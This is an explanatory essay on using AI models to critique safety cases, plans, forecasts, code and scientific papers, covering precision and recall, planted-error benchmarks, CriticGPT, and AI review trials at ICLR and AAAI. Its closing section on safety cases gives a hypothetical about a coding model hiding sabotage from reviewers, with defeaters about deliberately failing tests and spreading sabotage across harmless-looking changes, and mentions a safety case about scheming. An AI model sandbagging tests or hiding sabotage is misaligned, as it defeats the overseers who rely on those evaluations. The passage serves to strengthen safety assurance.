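# Using AI Models to Find Flaws in Safety Cases, Plans and Forecasts

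## What an AI critic does and how its work can be judged

An AI critic is an AI model asked to find flaws in a document, an argument or a prediction. The practice extends an older one, red teaming, in which people attack their own plan or conclusion to find where it is wrong. (Software testers also use the term for attempts to make a program or chatbot misbehave, but here the target is always an argument.) The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) recommends red teaming for exposing hidden biases and stress-testing plans, and suggests that it could have improved the official analysis before the Iraq war. The ministry also concedes that a formal red team takes time to assemble and that organisations often cannot spare the people.

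AI models make criticism cheap. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) paid about 30 cents a paper to have OpenAI's GPT-5.5 review psychology papers. Judging whether such criticism is any good is surprisingly difficult.

### Three kinds of document

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the first ones in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and carmakers, hospitals and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have since adopted the idea. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early cases for AI models would mostly rest on inability, the argument that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing.

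Suppose a developer argues that its model cannot help a beginner break into a company's network, citing a test in which the model solved only 2 of 40 hacking exercises. According to an appendix, the testers stopped every attempt after ten minutes, but customers will be able to leave the model running all night. A good critic should catch this difference, because the test result may be accurate and still be weak evidence of what the model can do with more time.

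Engineers call such a doubt a defeater, meaning a reason or piece of evidence that would count against a claim in a safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sorts defeaters by the part of the argument they affect. The ten-minute limit is an undercutting defeater because it breaks the step from the evidence to the claim. A faulty scoring script that marked solved exercises as failures would be an undermining defeater because it would make the evidence itself wrong. Evidence that a beginner had already broken into a test network with the model's help would be a rebutting defeater because it would directly contradict the claim. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends including defeaters in the case so that readers can see how it might fail. A critic can be expected to find the ten-minute limit by reading the document carefully, but it can't discover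 the faulty script without the test logs.

A plan describes what an organisation intends to do, and a risk report describes what it thinks could go wrong and how it has prepared. A company might promise to examine every alarm from its monitoring software within an hour. It has two reviewers on duty and each check takes fifteen minutes, so they can clear eight alarms an hour. Ten pages later, the company estimates that launch week will bring thirty alarms an hour. Neither page contains a mistake, so a reader has to compare the two numbers to find the flaw.

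A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step account of how events might unfold, usually with probabilities attached. A prominent example is *AI 2027*, which describes superhuman AI arriving within a few years. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, told the Lawfare podcast that it was one of many possible futures, the one its authors thought most likely. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK government's science office, GO-Science, instead presents five contrasting futures so that officials can test policies against each. Objecting that a future probably won't happen is therefore fair criticism of a scenario forecast, but it largely misses the purpose of a set of scenarios built for testing policies.

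A hypothetical forecaster gives a 70% chance that a company automates all its programming by June 2028, a 40% chance that a rival steals its model by December, and a 50% chance that both happen. The chance of both cannot be higher than the chance of either one, so the last figure can be at most 40%.

### Ways of running a critic

The simplest procedure is to give a model the document and ask for its flaws in a single prompt. The prompt's wording can greatly affect how many flaws the model finds. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into astrophysics papers and compared a one-sentence request for a referee's report with 978 lines of instructions. The long prompt raised the share of errors caught from 37% to 53% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and from 12% to 37% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 caught about 61% with either prompt.

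A second procedure is to produce objections first and choose among them afterwards. The charity evaluator GiveWell has a model write 20 to 30 possible criticisms of a research area, filter them for novelty and impact, and keep the best 15. Another model can also do the filtering. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used one copy of GPT-5 to list the mistakes in a paper and another to check the list and remove anything that was not a real mistake.

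Contradictory statements in a long document may be many pages apart, so a critic needs a way to keep track of what it has read. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that reads one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of the definitions and claims so far. With GPT-5.5, the program caught 72% of planted errors, compared with 60% for a single prompt. The improvement was largest for faulty reasoning in prose.

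A panel gives different jobs to several models, or to several copies of one model. The panel that Zubeldia and colleagues built has one part that fetches and reads the cited papers, another that checks equations with algebra software, a third that runs code on the numbers and a fourth that looks for any other flaws. Panel members can also play characters. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system that imitates a whole conference, with authors, a chair, and both knowledgeable and unknowledgeable reviewers. Military planners similarly use a "red cell" that adopts the enemy's viewpoint. A panel is less useful when its members make the same errors.

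The remaining procedure is to play the plan out. A reviewer writes down the first thing that happens, then what each party would do next given its own interests, and continues until the plan works or fails. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, recommends this in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* and gives an example from its own work. In one story, the group wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development. While writing the scene, they realised that much of the technology for verifying such a deal did not exist yet, so they went back and added a crash programme to build it. People did that by hand, but an AI model can write the next step or play one of the parties. AI Futures acknowledges the risk that a detailed story, which follows a single path, comes to seem more likely than it is.

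### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a critic's objections that are sound and matter. Recall is the share of the document's real flaws that the critic finds. Suppose a critic makes 15 objections to a document with 10 real flaws, and 3 of the objections correctly identify a different flaw each. Its precision is 3 out of 15, or 20%, and its recall is 3 out of 10, or 30%. The author has to read twelve bad objections to get three good ones, and the critic misses seven flaws.

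Raising recall tends to lower precision, and vice versa. If the same critic were asked for 30 objections, it might find two more flaws, which would raise recall to 50% but lower precision to 17%. A filter can only delete objections, so it may improve precision but can never improve recall. The right balance depends on how much work it takes to dismiss a bad objection. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) reports that staff needed about an hour to go through a batch of at least 15 objections. If one of them exposes a mistake in a large grant, that hour is well spent even at 20% precision.

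Anyone with enough patience and expertise can estimate precision by checking the 15 objections one at a time. Estimating recall also requires the total number of flaws, which is 10 in this example but unknown for a real document. An author who knew about all the flaws would have fixed them. Even a careful human review can't supply the total, because it finds only the flaws the reviewers notice.

The mathematician George Pólya proposed a partial solution to this problem for proofreaders in 1975, and *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) works out a justification. Suppose a text has *e* errors. One reader finds a fraction *p* of them and another finds a fraction *q*, so their lists contain *a* = *pe* and *b* = *qe* errors. If the readers find errors independently, about *c* = *pqe* errors appear on both lists, so *ab/c* estimates *e*. With lists of 6 and 5 errors and 3 in common, the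 estimate is 10.

The estimate is reliable only if the two models find flaws independently. Suppose a document has ten flaws, and five are of a kind that neither model ever notices. Each model finds four of the other five, with three in common. The formula then gives 4 × 4 ÷ 3, or about five, which leaves out the five flaws that neither model notices.

### Five substitutes for knowing every flaw

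Researchers therefore judge critics indirectly. The most controlled method is to plant flaws in a document and count how many the critic finds. Litvak put 100 errors into ten psychology papers, and the best system caught 71. Every system missed the same seven, all of which were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. This method gives a true recall figure, but only for the planted flaws, and the result depends heavily on who plants them. Litvak's first batch was so easy that the models caught nearly everything. Clumsy edits can also make planted flaws easier to spot. Raters who looked at 50 of the contradictions planted by Teo and colleagues found that 34% did not flow from the surrounding sentences. Nobody knows whether real papers contain the same kinds of flaws, or in the same proportions.

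Planting errors in a document is not enough to measure a critic's precision, because the document also has flaws of its own, and an objection that matches no planted error may still be right. Zubeldia and colleagues therefore also ran the critics on unaltered copies and checked whether their clear-cut objections were correct. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. Bianchi and colleagues measured precision and recall on different material, so their two figures are informative but can't be read as one critic's score on one test. Human checkers confirmed 263 of 316 objections to published AI papers, a precision of 83%, while recall was 60% on 90 errors that the team had planted in five of its own papers.

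Testing critics on flaws that experts have already found avoids the artificiality of planted ones. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) tested models on 245 papers that their own authors had withdrawn over a critical error. OpenAI's o3, allowed five objections per paper, identified the critical error in 48% of them. I find this test more convincing than any planted set would be on its own, because these are real mistakes that researchers initially missed.

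Tests based on known errors have limits too. Each paper comes with only one known error, so the test cannot show whether the critic's other four objections are right. It also leaves out flaws that no expert has noticed yet, which may be the hardest kind to find. Deciding whether an objection matches the known error also takes judgement. Zhang and Abernethy had two AI models judge the same set of o3's reports, and one counted hits in 80% of papers while the other counted hits in 50%. The 48% figure is the share of papers in which both judges counted a hit.

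Another way to judge an AI critic is to have experts rate its objections. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, some written by human reviewers and some by AI. They judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether a correct one was significant, and then whether it came with enough evidence. Of GPT-5.2's criticisms, 60% passed all three tests, compared with 48% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Expert rating is the best available measure of precision, and it distinguishes objections that are only correct from those that are also worth raising. It is slow, however, and these ratings took 469 hours, or nine to ten minutes per criticism. It also doesn't measure recall, because experts who rate a list of objections are not looking for flaws the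 list missed.

It is easier to measure whether authors change anything in response to criticism. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial on 31,020 preprints and emailed AI feedback on about half of them to their authors. Those authors posted 12.55% more revisions over the next month than the others, or about one extra revision for every 200 papers. The other authors got no email, so a reminder that the paper existed might explain part of the effect. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), 27% of conference reviewers who received AI comments on their reviews updated them. Changes show that people took the criticism seriously enough to act, but not that it was right, and an author may fix three trivial points and leave a fatal flaw alone.

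A critic's objections to a forecast can be checked against later events. AI Futures' *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checked the group's own scenario and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. That result would have seemed to support a critic who had called the scenario too fast, but AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the same forecasters' dates for automated programming earlier again, Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028. Events don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they arrive late, and a forecast can come true despite bad reasoning or fail despite good reasoning. They are even less useful for judging criticism of safety cases. You would expect a year without a break-in from a safe model, but also from a dangerous one that nobody had yet misused. If the developer fixes the flaw the critic found, the predicted accident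 never happens and the critic gets no credit.

### When a review finds nothing

A reader learns very little from a critic's report of no serious flaws without knowing the critic's recall, the share of such flaws it catches. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a document has a serious flaw, and a critic that never raises false alarms reports nothing. If the critic catches 90% of serious flaws, the chance that one is present falls to about 9%. If it catches 30%, the chance falls only to about 41%.

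The withdrawn papers show how misleading it can be when an AI critic reports no problems. Each paper had an error serious enough for its authors to retract it, yet Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, reported no problem in 64.9% of them. The file format may have contributed to this, though a user who saw only the clean report could not have known it. When Zhang and Abernethy supplied the papers' source text instead of PDFs, the share in which the model named the known error rose from 11% to 24%.

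According to AISI, a failed search for flaws in a safety case should be trusted only if there are positive reasons to think the search was reliable, such as a red team with the skill and incentive to succeed. A rough equivalent for an AI critic is to plant a few serious flaws in a copy of the document and check whether the critic finds them. If it misses them, its failure to find flaws in the original means almost nothing. A critic that finds the planted flaws but none in the original provides some evidence that the original has no flaws of the same kind.

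## AI critics tested on code and scientific papers

Researchers have measured AI critics most carefully on code and scientific papers, where experts can often establish whether an objection is right. The work began with a simpler task. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, the summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom, and the correct criticism was that it takes place in a video game.

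The team asked paid workers to list every flaw they could find in a summary, either alone or with eight of the model's criticisms to consult. Some summaries contained a flaw that another worker had deliberately hidden. Workers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's help.

Someone who sees eight ready-made criticisms might accept bad ones. To check for this, the people who had written the misleading summaries rated the criticisms. They judged 71% of those from assisted workers to be valid, and 73% of those from unassisted workers, so the help had little effect on accuracy. Assisted workers still missed more than half of the hidden flaws, in a task that took people about ten minutes at most.

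### What a model can detect but not explain

Saunders and colleagues also trained the same model to answer yes or no to whether a summary had any flaw, which let them compare its ability to detect flaws with its ability to describe them. The model wrote two summaries for the same question, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. In the first, they took the summary that the model rated as less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model criticised both summaries, a person judged how serious each valid criticism was, and the researchers took the summary with the less serious criticism.

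Choosing summaries by the yes-or-no rating gave better results than choosing them by the written criticisms, so the rating contained information about quality that the criticisms left out. This gap was about as wide in large models as in small ones. But on two of four artificial tasks, addition and reading comprehension, the written criticisms led to better choices than the rating.

The model may have detected flaws that it did not report, or it may have predicted flaws without identifying them, by recognising the writing style of workers who tended to produce poor summaries. In either case, a short list of criticisms can understate the chance that a document is flawed. A user could ask the model for the probability of a serious flaw as well as the list, and check the document again if the probability is high and the list is empty.

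### Training a critic on planted bugs

OpenAI next turned to code, where people can agree more easily on what counts as a mistake. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, built CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that comments on code written by ChatGPT. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards outputs that people rate highly. The training went as follows:

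1. A contractor took code that ChatGPT had written, added a subtle bug and described the bug as if reporting it in a code review. The contractor also had to check that an existing AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.
2. The critic wrote several critiques of the altered code.
3. The contractor compared three of these with the description from the first step. For each one, the contractor rated whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed anything serious, whether it included trivial complaints or bugs that did not exist, and how good it was overall.
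4. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict the overall ratings.
5. OpenAI adjusted the critic so that its critiques scored higher with the reward model.

The planted bug gave contractors something definite to look for. When they compared critiques of unaltered code, they disagreed more about which one was better, and critics trained only on those comparisons performed much worse.

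CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did when they reviewed code themselves. The contractors were a reasonable comparison because they had a median of five years' experience in Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they sometimes did not know the software libraries involved. The team concedes that some people could surely beat the model.

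Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time on code with ChatGPT's own mistakes. The second test was also biased, because it used only mistakes that a person had already spotted. Before the team added a search step, training on planted bugs had taught CriticGPT to leave out many kinds of error that contractors seldom planted.

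### Finding more bugs and inventing more

Useful and useless comments can appear in the same critique, as one published example shows. ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". CriticGPT correctly pointed out a security hole: the function only checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so a folder whose name began the same way would also pass. CriticGPT also complained that the function could read files but not write to them, although nobody had asked for a function that could write.

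Critiques with more comments caught more bugs, but they also contained more trivial complaints and more invented bugs. To control the balance, the team added a search step after training. A program made the critic quote a passage of the code and comment on it, kept the best of several attempts, and then made it quote another passage. This produced 28 candidate critiques of different lengths. The program chose the one with the highest value of

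*R* + *λh*,

where *R* is the reward model's score, *h* is the number of passages the critique comments on, and *λ* is a bonus for each one. Suppose a short critique has a score of 2.0 and two comments, and a long one has a score of 1.4 and five comments. With no bonus, the program picks the short critique. With a bonus of 0.3 per comment, the totals are 2.6 and 2.9, and it picks the long one.

Raising *λ* therefore increases recall but lowers precision. McAleese and colleagues could not say which setting was best, because that depends on how people use the critiques. They also acknowledged that CriticGPT's rate of invented bugs and trivial complaints was still quite high.

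A better critic can catch more errors while making fewer comments. In the psychology papers that Litvak seeded with 100 errors, GPT-5.5 made 704 comments and caught 66 of the errors without extended reasoning, and made 512 comments and caught 71 with it. Nobody checked how many of the other comments were right, but the author would have had almost 200 fewer to read.

### Humans, models and teams

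OpenAI also tested contractors who started from a critique that CriticGPT had already written. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. The three arrangements compared as follows on code with ChatGPT's own mistakes:

| Who wrote the critique | Serious problems covered | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | More than a contractor alone | Most |
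| Contractor with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT alone | Between the other two |

The human mostly filtered CriticGPT's critiques. For a given number of invented problems, the team covered more real ones than CriticGPT could at any setting of *λ*. But readers did not clearly value this. They preferred the team's critiques to a lone contractor's 60% of the time, and CriticGPT's alone about as often, at 63%.

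These experiments measured the quality of critiques. McAleese and colleagues also tested whether critiques help people reach the right conclusion, using problems from programming contests. They gave contractors two solutions, one that passed the contest's automatic tests and one that failed, and asked them to pick the correct one within 20 minutes without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. The team suspects that the bugs were too hard for the critic to find, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution, while the critic had only one attempt to find what was wrong with an incorrect one.

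CriticGPT did better in another test. The team ran it on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated as flawless, most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the help of the critique. In 24% of those cases, the reviewer found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the answers rated flawless. Some of the difference may come from reviewers believing the critiques too readily. But CriticGPT had also selected which answers to send back, and directing people to the documents that most need a second look is useful in itself.

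### Published papers with confirmed errors

A scientific paper is much longer than a typical piece of ChatGPT's code, and its mistakes can be in equations, tables or images as well as text. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a test called SPOT from 83 papers with 91 known errors. They found the errors in withdrawal notices and on PubPeer, a website where readers report problems with published work, and kept only those that the papers' authors had acknowledged. Of the 91 errors, 37 were in equations or proofs and 27 were duplicated images. Thirty-two of the errors led to retractions and the other 59 to published corrections.

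Each model had to list the errors in a paper and say where they were. An answer counted only if it gave the right location and another AI model agreed that it described the known error. The leading models of early 2025 did badly:

| Model | Recall | Precision | Errors found in at least one of four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 21.1% | 6.1% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 10.1% | 3.1% | 25.9% |
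| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning (Anthropic) | 6.0% | 3.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 6.0% | 2.8% | 17.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without it | 5.8% | 3.2% | 14.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

SPOT counts every objection that matches no known error as false, so its precision figures do not give the share of objections that are true, as *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out. SPOT's papers have only about 1.1 known errors each. In the published AI papers that Bianchi and colleagues checked, people confirmed an average of 4.4 mistakes per paper. If SPOT's papers have that many further mistakes, a critic that found every real mistake and invented nothing would have a precision of only 20%. Most of these further mistakes would be minor, though. Of the 263 mistakes that human reviewers confirmed for Bianchi and colleagues, the reviewers considered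 only 86 substantive.

SPOT's assumption was probably close to right for the 2025 models. Experts reviewed the objections that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro raised in case studies from mathematics and materials science, and found only one real error that SPOT had not listed, a wrong unit of measurement. In a withdrawn mathematics paper, both models objected only to the one section that the real error did not affect.

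The AI critics' objections could sound convincing even when they were wrong. For example, o3 mistakenly reported a contradiction in a paper that recommended an acid concentration of 0.006 to 0.016 but used acid at 0.2 in its experiments. The lower figures were for the final mixture, and the higher one was for the acid before it was added. A reader who did not know the chemistry could easily have accepted the objection.

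### How far scores have moved

A year later, Google researchers tested their Paper Assistant Tool on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science papers (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*). A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 errors, or 55.2%. The tool, which uses the same model, found 26, or 89.7%. It divides a paper into sections, gives the harder ones more computing time, combines the resulting reports, and uses web search to check them for invented references.

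The Google team compares these results with o3's 21.1%, which makes the progress look larger than it was. That figure covers all of SPOT, including the duplicated images, none of which o3 found even in four attempts. On the 48 errors that a reader could detect without looking at images, o3's recall was already 34.6%. Google also used a more lenient grader, which accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. SPOT's creators chose papers from 2024 onwards so that models would be unlikely to have seen them in training, but newer models are more likely to have seen them.

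The comparison between Gemini 3.1 Pro alone and the full tool is cleaner, because both were tested on the same errors with the same grader. The full tool found ten more of the 29 errors, which is a large gain. But its 89.7% recall doesn't measure how many false objections an author would also have to read.

Scores are also higher in newer tests with planted errors, though the tests differ too much in difficulty to show a single trend. In late 2025, *FLAWS* (2025) tested five leading models on 713 errors, each of which undermined a central claim of a paper. GPT-5 did best, finding 39.1% of the errors when it could name ten suspect passages. In 2026, GPT-5.5 with the long prompt caught 81% of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in machine-learning papers and 61% of those they planted in astrophysics papers. Their panel of specialised reviewers caught 77% and 71% respectively. A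 small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews caught less than 3% in either field. It was a much weaker model to begin with, but the result suggests that learning to write like a reviewer does not teach a model to find errors.

Models' scores on the 2026 benchmark *SciReview* depend heavily on how false objections are treated. Experts planted conceptual errors in research texts, and GPT-5.4 had the highest recall, finding 62% of them. When the researchers gave no credit for any run that contained even one false objection, its score fell to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 45%. Gemini would therefore suit a reader who has to investigate every objection.

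The newest systems clearly find many more errors than systems from early 2025 did. There is less evidence that they also make fewer false accusations, because several of the most prominent results include only recall.

### The trial at ICLR 2025

Conferences have tested AI feedback on a much larger scale, but have mostly asked whether people use and like it. The largest randomised trial was at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference. The AI commented on the human reviews and did not look for errors in the papers. According to *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, the AI asked reviewers to make vague comments more specific, pointed out questions that the paper already answered, and flagged rude remarks.

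The organisers randomly divided the papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would get AI feedback. This assigned 22,467 reviews to get feedback and left 22,364 without it for comparison. Five linked copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote, merged and checked the comments, and 18,946 reviews received them. Only the reviewer and the conference's chairs could see the comments.

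The comments clearly caused people to edit, since 27% of the reviewers who received them revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the comparison group. But a reviewer who followed the AI's advice could make a mistaken objection more specific without correcting it.

Two AI researchers then compared old and new versions of 100 revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the new version 89% of the time. The organisers had chosen these from reviews where the reviewer adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the figure does not describe a typical review. The researchers judged clarity and usefulness, and did not check the criticisms against the papers.

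Authors wrote 6% longer replies when their reviewer was in the feedback group, which could mean the discussion was better or just longer. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of the others. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, and even a large one would not have shown which decisions were right.

The AI came closest to checking facts when it told reviewers that they had overlooked something. One reviewer asked how a method performed on the language model Llama, and the AI replied that a table in the paper seemed to give those results. The reviewer changed the question to ask about a newer version of Llama. Such corrections were rare because the designers required the AI to be certain and to quote the relevant passage. They accepted that it would miss many oversights so that it would make few false accusations.

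### The AI reviews at AAAI-26

The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence had an AI review the papers themselves. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers in the main review phase received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system examined each paper in five stages, from its overall story to its technical correctness, and could run code and search the web. It then criticised and revised its own draft. The AI did not score papers or replace any human reviewers. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

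The organisers received 5,834 responses to a voluntary survey of authors, reviewers and senior committee members. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors. They also thought AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors (by 0.22 points) and to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points). Respondents knew which reviews came from the AI, and nobody checked whether the errors it identified were real, so an author might well have counted a confident but wrong criticism as an error identified.

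Every paper got an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether the reviews led to better decisions. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their view of a paper. The rest may have already noticed most of what the AI review said, or they may have ignored it.

The organisers therefore ran a separate test on 783 errors that an AI model had planted in papers from the previous year's conference. The full system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It caught 76% of the errors in technical correctness but only 45% of the errors about a paper's significance. The stage specialising in significance had caught 53%, so the system lost some valid objections when it combined its findings into one review.

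Jayaram and colleagues collected better evidence of whether the Paper Assistant Tool's objections were correct when they offered it to authors before the deadlines of two other computer science conferences. Authors know their own proofs and can usually tell whether an objection is right. At STOC, a conference on the theory of computing, 12% of the 124 authors who answered the survey said the tool had found a theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. At ICML, a machine-learning conference, 35% of 733 respondents said the same. Vijay Vazirani, a computer scientist and STOC author, said it had found "a subtle though fatal bug in my algorithm".

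In both surveys, more than 90% of authors found the tool mostly or very helpful, but only 56% at STOC and 65% at ICML said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. An author may be grateful for one important correction among several false ones, so the share of satisfied users is a poor measure of the tool's precision.

The AAAI survey also suggests that humans and AI notice different things. Among reviewers and committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) found a similar split in reviews of graduate students' data-analysis projects. The AI was good at catching faulty code and invalid statistical methods but worse at interpreting results and applying knowledge of the subject. Some experts who judged reviews for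 Kim and colleagues also praised the AI for reading the authors' code and finding places where it did not match the paper.

This is a better argument for using both human and AI reviewers than the CriticGPT experiment, where the contractors mainly removed the model's bad comments. A reviewer who first reads the document alone can also find flaws that the AI would have missed.

### From bugs to plans and forecasts

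A programmer who doubts CriticGPT's warning about the "/safedir" function can create a folder called "/safedir2" and ask the function to open a file in it to see whether it opens. A mathematician can often check an objection to a proof in a similar way. The Paper Assistant Tool produced a counterexample to a false claim in one of the SPOT papers, which Gemini 3.1 Pro had accepted when used alone.

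Tools for running code and looking up papers also help the critic find errors. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same instructions with and without these tools. In astrophysics, the tools raised the share of numerical errors it caught from 79% to 91%, and of mathematical errors from 55% to 71%. For general problems, such as a conclusion that did not follow from the results, the share was 58% without the tools and 56% with them.

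Only some flaws in plans and forecasts are easy to prove. If a company can check eight alarms an hour and expects thirty, a critic can use arithmetic to show that the company won't be able to check them all. The critic might also object that staff will stop taking alarms seriously after a week of false ones. That objection may be more important, but nobody can test it by running the plan on a computer. Saunders and colleagues anticipated this difficulty, noting that a criticism of a proposal for dealing with climate change might raise economic questions as hard to answer as the original question.

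High scores on code and papers are therefore good evidence that AI critics can find contradictions and calculation errors in a plan, but much weaker evidence that they can find good objections that depend on how people or institutions will behave. It would also be harder to train a critic to find those objections the way OpenAI trained CriticGPT, by planting errors for it to find, because experts might not agree that a planted assumption about human behaviour was bad.

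Invented flaws are also harder to dismiss in plans than in code. A programmer can rule out an imaginary bug with one test, but a team may still be discussing an imaginary flaw in a plan after several meetings. Even an apparent contradiction between two numbers can take expert knowledge to resolve, as o3's mistake about the acid showed. A critic of a safety case could similarly mistake two alarm rates for a contradiction if one was measured before an automatic filter and the other after it.

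## Searching safety cases for weaknesses

Objections to a plan or forecast can be hard to test, but a safety case at least makes clear which claims and evidence a critic can challenge. Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom. A critic can challenge one part at a time, and the author can see which part each objection would weaken. Since 2024, researchers have asked AI models to criticize safety cases in this way for cars, medical pumps, air traffic control and a particle accelerator.

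### Attacking a case node by node

Suppose a developer sells an AI model that writes software, and has to argue that the model can't slip sabotage into a customer's code. Part of the safety case might look like this:

- Claim C1: The model cannot hide sabotage from the people who review its code.
  - Inference rule IR1: If the model could not hide sabotage in tests, it cannot hide it in customers' code.
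    - Claim C2: The model could not hide sabotage in tests.
      - Evidence E1: Reviewers caught 49 of the 50 bugs that testers told the model to hide.

Each item is a node. The evidence supports C2, and the inference rule carries the argument from C2 up to C1.

Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, in *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, give the full prompt with which they had an OpenAI model attack such trees in 2024. They used eliminative argumentation, a notation in which engineers write their doubts into the tree itself and then try to eliminate them. The prompt has five parts:

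1. The researchers tell the model that its job is to find defeaters, and explain what each kind of node is.
2. They set a strict format, in which every line gives a node's type, number and text, and the node it connects to.
3. They allow rebutting defeaters only for claims, undermining ones only for evidence and undercutting ones only for inference rules.
4. In some versions they add an example. The claim is that a light turns on, and the defeater is "Unless the bulb is defective".
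5. They ask the model to go through the nodes in turn, decide whether each one can have a defeater, and write its answers in the same format.

For the sabotage case, the procedure might produce these three defeaters:

- Rebutting C1: Unless the model can spread the sabotage over several changes that each look harmless.
- Undermining E1: But the model recognised the tests and failed them on purpose.
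- Undercutting IR1: Unless customers connect the model to tools that the tested version did not have.

An AI critic could write all three defeaters from the fragment alone, but it could not tell whether any of them is true. To check the second, for example, someone would have to read what the model wrote during the tests. Each defeater is a question for the author, who can answer it with new evidence, weaken the claim or record the remaining risk.

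The third defeater would apply to almost any safety case that relies on a model failing a test. It is useful if the developer forgot to consider tools, but it wastes reviewers' time if the safety case already addresses them.

People have raised that objection to a more realistic argument. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a robotics company that wants a frontier AI model to write code for its products. They began with a Google DeepMind safety case about scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own goals). One of their defeaters was that tools and supporting software could give the model abilities it lacked in testing. Their defeaters came from an earlier review of DeepMind's case, group brainstorming and drafting the new case.

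### The first experiments

Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues tried their prompt with GPT-4 Turbo on nine fragments of published safety cases. Eight fragments came from the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, from damage by its own beam. The other came from Canadian air traffic control. The original authors had listed 20 defeaters for these fragments, which the model did not see. Two people rated how reasonable the model's own defeaters were, from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable):

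| | No example in the prompt | One example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No background on the system | 4.72 | 2.94 |
| Background on the system | 4.00 | 3.89 |

The example helped greatly when the model had no background information but very little when it had some. Nine fragments are too few to show why. The team had concluded in an earlier paper, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024), that the same model "excels" in the notation, yet even the best result here was only "moderately reasonable" on the team's scale. Writing a defeater in the correct form is evidently much easier than thinking of a good one.

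*CoDefeater* (2024) reported better results with an older model, GPT-3.5, which received one claim at a time. The model fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had written and missed fewer than 15%. It was weakest on the safety case's unstated assumptions, but it suggested five defeaters that people had not.

CoDefeater's main result is a kind of recall, because it counts how much of a human-written list the model covered. The reasonableness ratings from the other experiment are closer to precision, because every poor suggestion the model made lowers them.

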